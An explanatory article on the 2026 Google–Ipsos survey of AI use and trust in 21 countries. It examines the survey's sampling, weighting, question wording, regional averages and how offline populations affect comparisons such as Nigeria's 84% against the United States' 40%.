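# The 2026 Google–Ipsos survey on AI use and trust in developing countries

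## What is the Google–Ipsos survey?

Google and Ipsos published a survey of 21 countries in January 2026. In it, 40% of respondents in the United States and 84% in Nigeria said they had used generative AI in the past twelve months. Respondents in most of the developing countries surveyed also reported more trust in AI than Americans and most Europeans did.

Google commissioned the survey, and Ipsos, a French market research and polling company, ran it between 22 September and 10 October 2025. About 1,000 adults aged 18 or over answered online in each of 21 countries, roughly 21,000 people in all (Ipsos, 2026). Eight of the countries are in Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Five are in the Americas (Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States) and five in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea).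 The other three are Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing material, and it uses the patterns in that material to produce its output. A chatbot is a program that people converse with by typing or speaking. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on generative AI. The two terms overlap, but a program that only makes images is generative AI and not a chatbot. A spam filter is also called AI, though it is usually neither of these. The survey question behind the 40% and 84% figures named those three chatbots and also covered making images, video or audio. "Generative AI use" therefore describes the answers better than "AI chatbot use", the label on the chart in Google's *From experimental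 to essential* (2026), the company's announcement of the results.

Only a small part of the questionnaire is about using AI. Ipsos lists every question, with the answers by country, in a document called a topline. The questions cover how much people know about AI, how far they trust it, and what they expect by 2050, including the possibility that humanity is destroyed. Others cover schools, governments' use of AI, and sharing personal information with technology companies.

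### Three waves

The survey is annual. Google's *Global Study Shows Optimism About AI's Potential* (2024) introduced the first report, "Our Life With AI", as part of the company's Digital Futures Project, and Google has kept that title for the series. The fieldwork for each wave has taken place in the autumn, and the report has come out the following January.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries | Joined | Left |
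|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 October to 6 November 2023 | 17 | | |
| Second | 17 September to 8 October 2024 | 21 | Canada, Chile, Italy, Nigeria, South Korea | Sweden |
| Third | 22 September to 10 October 2025 | 21 | Argentina, Ireland | Chile, Netherlands |

The names of the waves are confusing. Ipsos dated its release about the third wave 2026 but dated the topline for the same wave 2025. The second wave appears in Azevedo Lohr (2025), in *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2025*. A news report that mentions "the 2025 survey" could therefore mean the second or the third wave.

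Changes in the list of countries matter more. A comparison with the list in Ipsos (2024), the release on the first wave, shows that 15 countries have taken part every time. Nigeria is not one of them, so there is no Nigerian figure for 2023. The total that Ipsos prints beside the country results is a plain average of the countries that took part, so Ireland counts as much as India. Part of any change in the total between waves can therefore come from the change of countries. When Google writes that something holds "globally", it is usually quoting this average.

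### How 1,000 people can describe a country

In Pew Research Center's *Can you really gauge the sentiments of the total U.S. population* (2010), a reader asks how a survey of 1,146 people can represent a country of nearly 300 million. The pollsters' stock reply is that people who don't believe in random sampling should ask the doctor to take all of their blood next time. The comparison is only partly right. A few millilitres are enough because blood is well mixed, whereas people who live near each other or visit the same websites tend to be alike. A pollster who simply took the nearest 1,000 people would therefore get an unrepresentative group.

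Random selection solves this problem. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so nearly everyone could be chosen and the selection doesn't favor young, rich or keen people. A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, but statisticians can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

That calculation gives the margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, in which a share *p* gives a certain answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is

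1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With 1,000 people and an even split (*p* = 0.5, the least favourable case), the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The formula does not include population size, which matters only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the whole, so 1,000 randomly chosen people would describe India about as precisely as they would describe Ireland. The margin depends heavily on how many people answered. Ipsos put some of its questions about government to only half of the sample, and for 500 people the formula gives 4.4 points.

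Ipsos reports a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points for the full US sample. The estimate that 40% had used generative AI therefore has a range of about 37% to 43%. If Ipsos drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would produce a result within 3.2 points of the figure for all US adults.

The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population. Even with a perfect random sample, results can be wrong because a question is badly worded or because some of the people selected decline to answer. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, notes in a brief on sampling that random selection prevents bias in who is chosen, but low response rates can reintroduce it.

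### Where the respondents came from

Ipsos recruited its US respondents in one way and everybody else in another. It did the same in the two earlier waves.

The US sample came from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people whom Ipsos recruits by probability methods and invites to multiple surveys. Pew Research Center (2023) recruits a similar panel, the American Trends Panel, by drawing home addresses at random from across the country, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection. KnowledgePanel members answered the Google questions in English or Spanish.

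In the other 20 countries, Ipsos used its own online panels, the panels of partner companies, and river sampling. These panels are opt-in, meaning that their members signed up to take surveys online, often for small rewards. Baker and colleagues (2010), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found that panels of this kind supplied the largest share of online research and usually had far more members than probability panels. In river sampling, a company recruits people while they are online, for instance with an advertisement or a pop-up invitation, rather than drawing them from a standing pool. It asks them a few qualifying questions and sends them to a survey that needs respondents. Some are also invited to join a panel.

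Ipsos states that it "randomly" drew the samples outside the United States, which can mislead because it drew them from people who were already in its panels or within reach of its river sampling. Choosing randomly among volunteers does not produce a probability sample of a country, which starts from a list of the whole population, called a population frame. Ipsos acknowledges that these samples do not rely on a population frame "in the traditional sense". Companies also often treat how they select people from opt-in panels as a trade secret, and OPRE calls the process a "black box".

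### Weighting

Any method of finding survey respondents will reach too many people from some groups and too few from others. Pollsters usually correct this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the population on traits for which good figures exist.

Suppose that half of a country's adults finished secondary school and half did not, but that a sample of 1,000 contains 800 who did and only 200 who did not. Of the 800, 640 (80%) have used generative AI. Of the 200, 60 (30%) have. The raw result is 700 users out of 1,000, or 70%. To restore the balance, the pollster counts each of the 800 as 0.625 of a person (500 ÷ 800) and each of the 200 as 2.5 people (500 ÷ 200). The number of users becomes

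640 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5 = 400 + 150 = 550,

and the estimate falls from 70% to 55%.

The weighting has moved the estimate by 15 points without changing anyone's answer. The estimate now also depends heavily on 200 people, who represent half the country. If they resemble the other adults who left school early, the weighted figure is close to the truth. But they may be unusual because they took an online survey, in which case the weights magnify the resulting error.

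Outside the United States, Ipsos set targets for the make-up of each sample in advance, then weighted the results to match census data on gender, age, region and, where figures were available, education. It used raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the process until the sample matches on all of them. In the United States, Ipsos weighted by gender, age, region, education, race and ethnicity, household income, main language and whether people live in a metropolitan area.

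Weighting makes estimates less precise, and statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. In Leslie Kish's formula, it is the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. The invented example above has a design effect of about 1.56, so its 1,000 respondents give only as much precision as about 640 equally weighted ones. Ipsos gives a design effect of 1.5 for its samples outside the United States, which would make every 1,000 respondents equivalent to about 667.

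Ipsos publishes no margin of error for these samples because, it says, such margins "are not applicable to online non-probability polls". It instead gives a credibility interval, a measure of precision that relies on a statistical model rather than random selection. The interval is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points for each country, or 5.3 points after adjusting for the design effect. Ipsos does not show how it made this adjustment. The textbook correction, multiplying by the square root of 1.5, would give about 4.7 points, so the published figure is more cautious. Like a margin of error, the credibility interval does not account for differences between people who join online panels and people who do not.

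### Which of the countries are developing countries?

The term "developing countries" comes from news reports about the survey. Ipsos asked and tabulated its questions country by country, and Google's announcement grouped the results into the United States, Europe, Asia-Pacific and "emerging markets". Axios (2026), a US news outlet, kept "emerging markets" and contrasted it with "the most developed countries". The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua replaced "emerging markets" with "developing countries" in its retelling of the Axios story, *Paradoxically, Americans use AI less often than people in Nigeria and India*.

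Google uses the label "emerging markets" somewhat loosely. Its announcement gives India as an example of an emerging market. But the averages in its chart, 74% for emerging markets and 63% for Asia-Pacific, match the country figures only if India is counted in Asia-Pacific and the emerging markets are Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. This assumes that each country belongs to only one group.

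The term "developing country" has no official definition. Fernholz, in *The World Bank is eliminating the term “developing country”*, quotes the International Monetary Fund as saying that its own division between advanced and emerging economies "is not based on strict criteria". The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, stopped separating developing from developed countries in its main data publication in 2016, but its staff still use the word "developing". The World Bank's *Time to stop referring to the “developing world”* says they typically mean all low- and middle-income countries, of which it counts 135.

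The World Bank sorts countries into income groups with exact boundaries, based on gross national income per person. This is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year divided by the population. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the thresholds in force until June 2027. A country is lower-middle-income from $1,176 to $4,635, upper-middle-income above that and up to $14,375, and high-income beyond $14,375.

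Six of the 21 surveyed countries are below the World Bank's high-income threshold. In the World Bank's list for the previous year, India and Nigeria are lower-middle-income, and Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are upper-middle-income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) reports that six countries moved up a group in the latest revision. None of them was in the survey, so these classifications still hold. The other 15 surveyed countries, including Poland and the United Arab Emirates, are high-income.

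Under this definition, the survey covered four developing countries in its first wave. Nigeria joined in the second and Argentina in the third, bringing the total to six. None of the six is low-income. All three waves left out China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are middle-income countries with very large populations.

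## How much AI use did the survey find in each country?

In the six developing countries, between 65% and 84% of respondents said they had used generative AI in the past year. The average was 74%, compared with 58% in the 15 high-income countries. The survey had two questions about use, and the size of this gap depends a good deal on which one is compared. News reports have often mixed them up.

### Two questions about use

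Question 3 was "In the last twelve months, have you used an AI tool or application?", with no examples given. Question 4 began the same way but was about "generative AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude" and ended "or used AI to generate images, video, or audio?" Respondents could answer yes, no or not sure. The table gives the share who said yes to each question, from Ipsos's published topline. The last column comes from a later question about using AI "a lot".

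| Country | Income group | Any AI use (question 3) | Generative AI use (question 4) | Using AI "a lot" (question 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | 84% | 85% | 36% |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | 88% | 84% | 39% |
| India | Lower-middle | 86% | 83% | 44% |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 71% | 74% | 23% |
| Singapore | High | 72% | 71% | 21% |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | 72% | 70% | 27% |
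| Mexico | Upper-middle | 67% | 66% | 19% |
| Argentina | Upper-middle | 66% | 65% | 16% |
| Spain | High | 65% | 64% | 18% |
| South Korea | High | 72% | 64% | 25% |
| Ireland | High | 66% | 62% | 17% |
| Poland | High | 58% | 62% | 18% |
| Italy | High | 63% | 59% | 17% |
| Belgium | High | 61% | 56% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | High | 62% | 56% | 17% |
| Australia | High | 63% | 56% | 19% |
| Canada | High | 60% | 52% | 13% |
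| France | High | 58% | 51% | 12% |
| Germany | High | 56% | 47% | 20% |
| Japan | High | 46% | 42% | 9% |
| United States | High | 54% | 40% | 9% |
| Average of 21 countries | | 66% | 62% | 21% |

The figures of 40% for the United States and 84% for Nigeria come from question 4. On question 3, which is broader, the US figure is 14 points higher (54%) and the Nigerian figure is 4 points higher (88%), so the gap between the two countries shrinks from 44 points to 34. No other country's figures differ by more than 9 points between the two questions.

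So at least one American in eight reported using some AI tool but not generative AI. Ipsos did not ask which tools they meant, but a voice assistant or a translation app would qualify. On question 3, 16% of Americans answered "not sure", compared with 3% of Nigerian respondents. Another 29% of Americans said they had not used an AI tool, only 20 points more than the 9% in Nigeria. The United States is also the only country where Ipsos recruited its panel at random, so the unusual pattern could come from the panel as much as from the country.

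Question 4 is the better measure of the use of chatbots and similar tools because it names the products. Neither question measures how often people use AI, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in the year counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

### Exceptions to the rich–poor pattern

All six developing countries are among the top eight for generative AI use. The other two are the high-income countries of the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first, and Singapore, which ranks fifth.

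The United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and India are within two points of each other, well inside the 5.3-point credibility interval, so their order means little. Condia's *Nigeria tops global AI adoption charts as usage jumps 18 points* is right about first place only on question 3, where Nigeria leads India by just two points.

Below these three, the rates for rich and developing countries overlap. Singapore (71%) is ahead of South Africa, Mexico and Argentina, and Argentina (65%) is one point ahead of Spain and South Korea. Without Nigeria and India, the developing countries average 69%, which is still higher than most of the rich countries but much closer to Spain's rate than to Nigeria's.

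The high-income countries also differ widely from one another. Japan (42%) is about as low as the United States on question 4 and is the lowest of all on question 3. Google reports that majorities use a chatbot in "all but a few countries"; the exceptions are the United States, Japan and Germany. Ipsos reports a majority in 20 of the 21 countries because it uses question 3, on which only Japan lacks a majority.

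### Answers that contradict each other

Anyone who has used generative AI has used an AI tool, so the share saying yes to question 4 should never be higher than the share saying yes to question 3. But it was higher in three countries: Poland (62% against 58%), Brazil (74% against 71%) and the Emirates (85% against 84%). Rounding could explain nearly all of the one-point gap in the Emirates, but not the larger gaps in Poland and Brazil.

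Sampling error cannot explain these results either, because the same people answered both questions. At least about 4% of the Polish respondents said yes to the narrower question but not to the broader one.

This is probably partly because the broader question is vague. In Poland 19% were not sure whether they had used "an AI tool or application", the highest share in any country. Only 9% were not sure about question 4, where the mention of ChatGPT may have helped some people remember. Wording alone can shift answers by three or four points, so a difference of that size between countries is not evidence that AI use differs. Gaps of 34 or 44 points are far too big to be caused by wording.

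### Is the Nigerian figure 84% or 88%?

Much of the Nigerian coverage reports that 88% of Nigerian adults have used an AI chatbot. The figure comes from a Google announcement for Nigeria, which Aimuengheuwa (2026) reproduced in *Nigeria Writing the Playbook on AI, 88% Adults Use Chatbot*. According to the announcement, this is up 18 points from 2024, and the global average is 62%. Ashinze, in the News Agency of Nigeria story *Google report*, attributes the same numbers to a statement from Taiwo Kola-Ogunlade, Google's communications manager for West Africa.

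The announcement's 88% for Nigeria comes from question 3, which does not mention chatbots, while its 62% average comes from question 4. Nigeria is 22 points above the average on both questions (88% against 66% on question 3, and 84% against 62% on question 4). ITPulse's *AI usage places Nigerians 88% ahead of global average of 62%* (2026) gives the gap as 26 points, which is the difference between the announcement's two figures. Its headline is also misleading, because it can be read as saying that Nigeria is 88% ahead.

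Google's South African announcement used question 4 and reported that 70% of adults there had used an AI chatbot, according to the version carried by IT-Online, a South African technology site. Nigeria leads South Africa by 18 points if the figures in Google's Nigerian and South African announcements are compared. When both countries are compared on the same question, the lead is 14 points on question 4 and 16 on question 3.

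### Has AI use risen?

Ipsos and Google both report a steep rise in AI use, but their figures differ. Ipsos puts use at 66%, up 18 points from 2024 and 28 points from 2023. (Its release gives "18%" and "28%", but these are percentage points.) Google puts it at 62%, up 14 and 24 points. Both use the same earlier averages, 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, so at most one of the new figures is comparable with them.

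The toplines for 2023 and 2024 show the questions people were asked. The 2023 question mentions Bard, the earlier name of Google's Gemini chatbot.

| Fieldwork | What respondents said they had used | US | Nigeria | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "An AI application such as ChatGPT or Bard" | 20% | Not surveyed | 38% |
| 2024 | "an AI application (such as ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude)" | 29% | 70% | 48% |
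| 2025, question 4 | "generative AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Claude", or AI to make images, video or audio | 40% | 84% | 62% |
| 2025, question 3 | "an AI tool or application" | 54% | 88% | 66% |

Google's comparison is better because the earlier questions gave well-known chatbots as examples, as question 4 does and question 3 does not. The choice matters most in the United States, where use rose by 11 points in a year on Google's comparison and by 25 on Ipsos's. A 25-point rise is hard to believe, because the United States has the lowest use and Google's method gives a smaller rise for every country.

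Google's comparison is still not exact. Question 4 also covered images, video and audio, so some people who would have said no in 2024 may have said yes, which would exaggerate the rise. The older questions were about "an AI application" and gave chatbots only as examples, so some respondents may have counted other kinds of AI, which would make the earlier figures too high and the rise too small. Ipsos could have measured the net effect by asking half of the 2025 sample the old question, but the 2025 questions on use do not include the old wording. Some pollsters warn readers about such changes. For example, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) has a note under the chart with the different wording used in 2024. The Ipsos release has no such warning beside its 66%.

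The changing list of countries has little effect on the averages. For the 15 countries in all three waves, they are 38%, 47% and 62%, almost the same as the published ones. Google and Ipsos' *From innovation to application* (2025) made a similar check using the 16 countries in both of the first two waves, and found a rise from 38% to 47%.

For Nigeria, the closest comparison shows a rise from 70% to 84%, which is 14 points rather than the reported 18. If each year's figure has a credibility interval of 5.3 points, the interval for the change is about 7.5 points (5.3 × √2), so the rise is too large to be sampling error. It matches the average rise across the 19 countries surveyed in both years, and India, Japan and the Emirates also rose by 14 points each. The biggest increases were in Mexico (23 points), Poland (21) and Brazil (20). Germany went from 45% to 47%, a difference that could easily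 be sampling error.

The gap between developing and rich countries was there from the start. Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa took part in every wave, as did 11 of today's high-income countries:

| Average generative AI use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developing countries | 47% | 55% | 73% |
| Eleven high-income countries | 35% | 44% | 57% |
| Gap, in points | 11 | 11 | 16 |

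Brazil and Mexico account for most of the widening in 2025. The gap between India and the United States hardly moved across the three waves, at 40, 40 and 43 points, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one year's fieldwork. The consistency is weaker evidence about the populations themselves, because Ipsos recruited respondents in much the same way each time and any bias in the method would have recurred.

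### Google's regional averages

Google's chart gives generative AI use as 74% in emerging markets, 63% in Asia-Pacific, 57% in Europe and 40% in the United States. Each regional figure is a plain average of country results. For emerging markets, taking Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and the Emirates in that order, the sum is

(65 + 74 + 66 + 84 + 70 + 85) ÷ 6 = 444 ÷ 6 = 74.

For Asia-Pacific, with Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, it is

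(56 + 83 + 42 + 71 + 64) ÷ 5 = 316 ÷ 5 = 63.2.

Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* (2024) also puts India in Asia-Pacific in the country lists under its charts, as does Google's earlier report on the second wave.

The text of the 2026 announcement places India among the emerging markets. Moving it there would raise their average only from 74% to 75%, but would lower Asia-Pacific's from 63% to 58%, about the same as Europe's. Google's chart suggests that people in Asia and the Pacific use generative AI more than Europeans do, but India accounts for almost all of that difference. The six developing countries, which include India but not the Emirates, also average 74%.

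### Who uses AI, how much and for what

Across the 21 countries, use was highest among the young and the better educated. In Google's third-wave report, 79% of people under 35 used generative AI, as did 75% of the higher educated and 68% of those with higher household incomes, compared with 62% overall. Among Baby Boomers, 58% were non-users. The gap between men and women seems to have narrowed. In 2023, according to Google and Ipsos, 43% of men and 33% of women had used an AI application. The 2025 figure for men is 64%, only two points above the overall average.

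Google's figures for students also differ because they come from the two different questions about use. In the report, 79% of adult students use chatbots, while in Google's announcement 85% use "an AI tool".

The survey's only evidence on how much people use AI is question 6, and it is weak. Ipsos asked respondents which statement was closest to their opinion: that they already use AI "a lot" in their work or life, that they are open to doing more with it but would like to be more confident, or that they are not open to using it more. In the United States 9% chose "a lot", compared with 39% in Nigeria and 44% in India. Google calls this group "very regular users", but respondents decided for themselves what "a lot" meant, and someone who uses AI every day and wants to get better at it might well have picked the second statement.

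The share of respondents who use AI "a lot" varies widely among the developing countries. India and Nigeria are far ahead, together with the Emirates, but Mexico (19%) is level with Australia, and Argentina (16%) is below Germany and Belgium (both 20%). Fewer than half of German respondents had used generative AI, yet the share using AI "a lot" equals 43% of the share who had used it, close to Nigeria's 46% and well above the 23% in the United States. If these answers can be taken at face value, Germany and the United States both have few users, but Germany's are more likely to use AI heavily.

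Ipsos also asked which of 14 purposes people had used AI for. The percentages for each purpose are shares of AI users, although the topline doesn't label them that way. The US figure for learning something is 61%, which can't be a share of all respondents because only 54% had used AI at all.

| Purpose, among AI users | US | Argentina | India | Nigeria | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning something new or understanding a complex topic | 61% | 75% | 79% | 93% | 74% |
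| Learning or schoolwork | 41% | 57% | 72% | 86% | 55% |
| Work | 58% | 65% | 80% | 91% | 70% |
| Entertainment or exploration | 54% | 67% | 71% | 73% | 66% |
| Starting a business, making more money or changing careers | 17% | 44% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| Companionship or support, including mental health | 12% | 30% | 59% | 55% | 35% |

Using AI for business and careers divides the countries more clearly than any other use here. At least 44% of users in each of the six developing countries and the Emirates had used AI for this purpose, compared with 40% or less in every other country. The survey item is broad, however, so a Nigerian who said yes may have been looking for extra income rather than starting a company. Using AI for work divides the countries less clearly, since British users (74%) were more likely than Mexican or Argentine users to have done so. In 2024, Ipsos asked the work question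 only of users with a job, and the 2025 topline does not show whether it did so again.

Google's Nigerian announcement, as Aimuengheuwa printed it, presented percentages of AI users as percentages of all Nigerians, including the claim that 80% of "Nigerians" were using AI to explore a new business or career. Among all Nigerian respondents, the share is closer to 67% to 70%, depending on which question defines a user. The same calculation for the United States gives 7% to 9%. Counting all respondents instead of only users raises the ratio of the Nigerian share to the American one from about 5 to at least 7.

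Gomes (2026), Google's chief technologist for learning, reports in *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"* that learning has become the top motivation for using AI for the first time. The survey asked only whether people had used AI for each purpose, not what motivated them. The top item in 2025, learning something new or understanding a complex topic, was not among the four purposes on the general list in 2024. "Learning or schoolwork" appeared in both years, and its average among users fell from 61% to 55%. Entertainment fell from 76% to 66%, so learning took first place partly because fewer users reported using AI for entertainment and partly because Ipsos had added another learning item.

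## Whom do the samples represent?

Ipsos designed its US sample to represent all adults, including those with no internet access. Its Nigerian sample can represent at most the adults who are online, and roughly half of Nigeria's people are offline. The 40% for the United States and the 84% for Nigeria are therefore shares of different kinds of population. If nobody offline uses generative AI, the share among all Nigerian adults is closer to 50% than to 84%, and it may be no higher than in the United States.

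### Who could take part

Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel members by drawing addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list of occupied residential addresses. *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), an Ipsos memo on its methods, describes mailing invitations with a dollar as an incentive and telephoning some of the households that don't reply. Ipsos gives households without internet access or email a free tablet and pays for their mobile data. An American who had never been online before joining the panel could therefore have answered Google's questions.

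The tablets don't completely solve the problem. NORC, a US research organisation, points out that people who avoid the internet create coverage problems even for online panels that recruit at random. But there are not many of them. In the 2021 American Community Survey, 9.7% of US households had no internet subscription. Other people decline to join. Researchers telephoned more than 600 people who had refused to join KnowledgePanel and found that they did not differ significantly from members in risk factors for alcohol dependence. This result is much less reassuring for surveys of technology than for surveys of drinking.

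Nigerians had to be online already to join a survey panel or see a river-sampling invitation, so those who don't use the internet had no chance of selection. The resulting error is called coverage error.

Ipsos says it adjusts each sample to be "representative of each country's population". But *93% of Nigerians use AI to master complex topics* (Umeh, 2026) describes the Nigerian sample as representing "the country's online population", and Ashinze does the same for Nigeria, India, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates. The two journalists probably took the phrase from the same publicity material. "Online population" is the more accurate description, although Umeh's article also reports the results as percentages of "Nigerian adults".

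The answers suggest that the Nigerian sample is unrepresentative. Only 5% of Nigerian respondents said they knew nothing about AI, compared with 18% of American and 21% of Japanese respondents. The share among all Nigerians is probably higher, since tens of millions of them are offline.

### Why weighting can't replace people who are offline

Weighting can let people who are online stand in for offline people of the same age, sex, region and education, but it can't add anyone who was never in the sample. The substitution works if the two groups would have given similar answers. They might for many questions, but they plainly would not for a question about chatbots that run over the internet.

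In India, for example, Waghmare (2026) reports in *More pre-teens in India have used the internet* that nearly all people in their twenties use the internet but fewer than a quarter of those over 60 do. When Ipsos weights its online sample to match the census, a 65-year-old respondent represents all older Indians, even though most of them don't use the internet, let alone AI.

Suppose that a country has equal numbers of younger and older adults, that nobody offline uses generative AI, and that an online panel represents internet users of each age perfectly:

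| Invented example | Younger adults | Older adults | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are online | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Generative AI use among those online | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Generative AI use among everyone | 81% | 18% | 49.5% |

A sample of internet users would give 82.5%. Three-quarters of them would be young, so the pollster would count the older ones more until each age group made up half of the total. The weighted result would be

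0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

The true figure for all adults is 49.5%. Weighting removed only 7.5 points of the 33-point error. The weighted estimate of 75% also no longer describes the online population, where use is 82.5%. Samples drawn online and then weighted to the census, like the Nigerian one, have the same problem, so even "online population" describes them only roughly.

People who are offline are more likely to be poor, less educated, rural, disabled or female, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report from the mobile operators' trade association. Adding education to the weights would therefore help somewhat, but an online survey would still reach only the people in each group who are online.

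### How many Nigerians are online?

The share of all adults who use generative AI is

(share online × use among those online) + (share offline × use among those offline).

If nobody offline uses AI, the share of all Nigerian adults who use it is 84% times the share who are online. Nigeria's figure would then be higher than the US figure of 40% only if more than about 48% (40 ÷ 84) of Nigerian adults are online.

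Estimates of internet use in Nigeria vary widely around that figure. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) explains that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, counts anyone who has gone online in the last three months on any device. Digital Watch, a digital policy site, gives the ITU's figure for Nigeria as 35%. It doesn't date the figure, but the data on that page typically cover 2018 to 2023. DataReportal's *Digital 2024* (2024) put social media users at 16.2% of Nigeria's population and 35.7% of its internet users, which implies that about 45% of Nigerians were online at the start of 2024. Intelpoint, a data site, reports that just over 54% were offline in January 2025, which leaves about 46% online.

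The World Bank interviewed 1,000 people in Nigeria in 2024 for *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025). Interviewers asked 540 of them whether they had used the internet in the past three months, and 92 said yes and 440 said no. They didn't ask the other 460, apparently because those people had answered yes to the previous question. If that question was also about internet use, 552 of the 1,000 were online. These counts are unweighted, and the World Bank warns against reading them as estimates for the population.

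The highest figures come from the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, which collects data from operators. Zawya reports 148.2 million internet subscribers in December 2025, or 68.3% of the population. allAfrica's *Nigeria Internet Penetration Reaches 53% As Telcos Expand Networks* gives 53% for January 2026, also from the regulator, but that figure may cover only broadband.

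| Source | What it counts | Share online | Implied generative AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, from the ITU | People, undated | 35% | 30% |
| DataReportal | People, early 2024 | 45% | 38% |
| Intelpoint | People, January 2025 | 46% | 38% |
| allAfrica, from the regulator | Operators' data, January 2026 | 53% | 45% |
| World Bank | Survey respondents, 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| Zawya, from the regulator | Subscriptions, December 2025 | 68% | 57% |

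The last figure is almost certainly too high. One person can have several subscriptions, and 148.2 million is more than Nigeria's adult population, which is about 115 million based on DataReportal's figures.

The estimates of 45% and 46% are probably too low for adults, because they are shares of the whole population, and only about half of Nigerians are adults. If children go online at half the rate of adults, then 45% of the population being online means that about 60% of adults are, and generative AI use among all adults would be about 51%. The Guardian Nigeria's *130m Nigerians lack mobile Internet access* cites a GSMA estimate that 130 million Nigerians lived within reach of mobile broadband in 2024 but didn't use it. That is more than the adult population, so it must include many children.

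The most reasonable estimates for Nigerian adults are therefore roughly 46% to 51%, which is 6 to 11 points above the American 40%, rather than 44 points above. Of Nigeria's 115 million adults, 84% would be about 97 million users, while 46% would be about 53 million.

### The same calculation for India

India has better data. The National Statistics Office's *Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) covered 142,065 people in 34,950 households across towns and villages between January and March 2025. According to Waghmare, it found that 60% of Indians had used the internet. The Google–Ipsos figure for India was 83%, so generative AI use among all adults would be

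83% × 60% = 50%.

India would fall to the US level if 48% of adults were online. Children make less difference in India than in Nigeria because 54% of Indians aged five to nine had been online, not far below the figure for everyone. A separate study of more than 87,000 people, reported in Manifest's *61% internet users in India consumed short-video content in 2025*, found that 38% of the population were not active internet users. With 62% online, the result is almost the same, at 51%. GSMA's estimate of the usage gap in India is higher, at 690 million people, but it covers only mobile internet.

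So India's lead over the United States survives the calculation, though it shrinks from 43 points to about 10.

### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that nobody offline uses generative AI is reasonable but not exactly true. Some people use a relative's phone, and someone offline for the last three months may have tried a chatbot earlier in the year. Counting these people would raise the Nigerian and Indian figures a little. Weighting adds another error of uncertain size. In the invented example, multiplying the weighted 75% by the 60% who are online gives 45%, 4.5 points below the true figure.

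A more doubtful assumption is that panel members use AI about as much as other people online. If 55% of Nigerian adults are online, 73% of those online would have to use generative AI for Nigeria to match the United States' 40% (40 ÷ 0.55). The survey found 84%, so an overstatement of 11 points would remove Nigeria's lead. In India, with 60% online, it would take 16 points.

Some evidence suggests that the overstatement in India could be that large. The Free Press Journal's *India’s Internet User Base Crosses 950 Million In 2025* reports that only about 44% of the country's internet users had used AI features, which included voice search, AI filters and chatbots. The questions differed, and people may not recognise a filter as AI, but 44% is far below 83%.

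Another way to make the comparison is to leave out Americans who are offline. If the 9.7% of US households without an internet subscription contain about the same share of adults, and none of those adults use generative AI, then use among the remaining adults is 40 ÷ 0.903, or about 44%. The gap with Nigeria is still 40 points. Coverage error therefore greatly weakens the claim that Nigerians in general use AI more than Americans, but has little effect on the claim that Nigerians who are online use it more than Americans who are online.

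The published measures of precision don't account for any of this. After adjustment for weighting, they are 3.2 points either way for the United States and 5.3 elsewhere. Combining the two gives a range of about 6 points either side of the 44-point gap (√(3.2² + 5.3²) = 6.2). Counting people who are offline had a much larger effect, lowering the Nigerian estimate by more than 30 points. Ipsos mentions coverage error as a possible problem but doesn't estimate its size in any country.

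### Who joins an opt-in panel?

Evidence on opt-in panels suggests that their members probably use AI more than other people online. Some of this evidence comes from an Ipsos memo promoting KnowledgePanel, its probability-based panel, so Ipsos had a reason to stress the weaknesses of opt-in panels. But Ipsos also sells access to opt-in panels and used them for Google's survey in 20 countries, where the same weaknesses apply.

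The memo relies mainly on a study by Yeager and colleagues, who gave the same questionnaire to nine American samples. Two were probability samples, one recruited by random telephone dialling and the other from KnowledgePanel, and seven came from opt-in panels. The researchers compared the answers with reliable outside figures on 13 demographic traits, such as marital status and home ownership, and nine other matters, including health, drinking and having a passport. The opt-in samples were always less accurate, and weighting by demographic traits did not remove their errors. A later study, with KnowledgePanel and six opt-in samples, reached the same conclusion.

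The opt-in samples also differed a good deal from one another. Ipsos drew on a mixture of sources outside the United States, so some of the difference in results between, say, Poland and Italy could come from the panels used.

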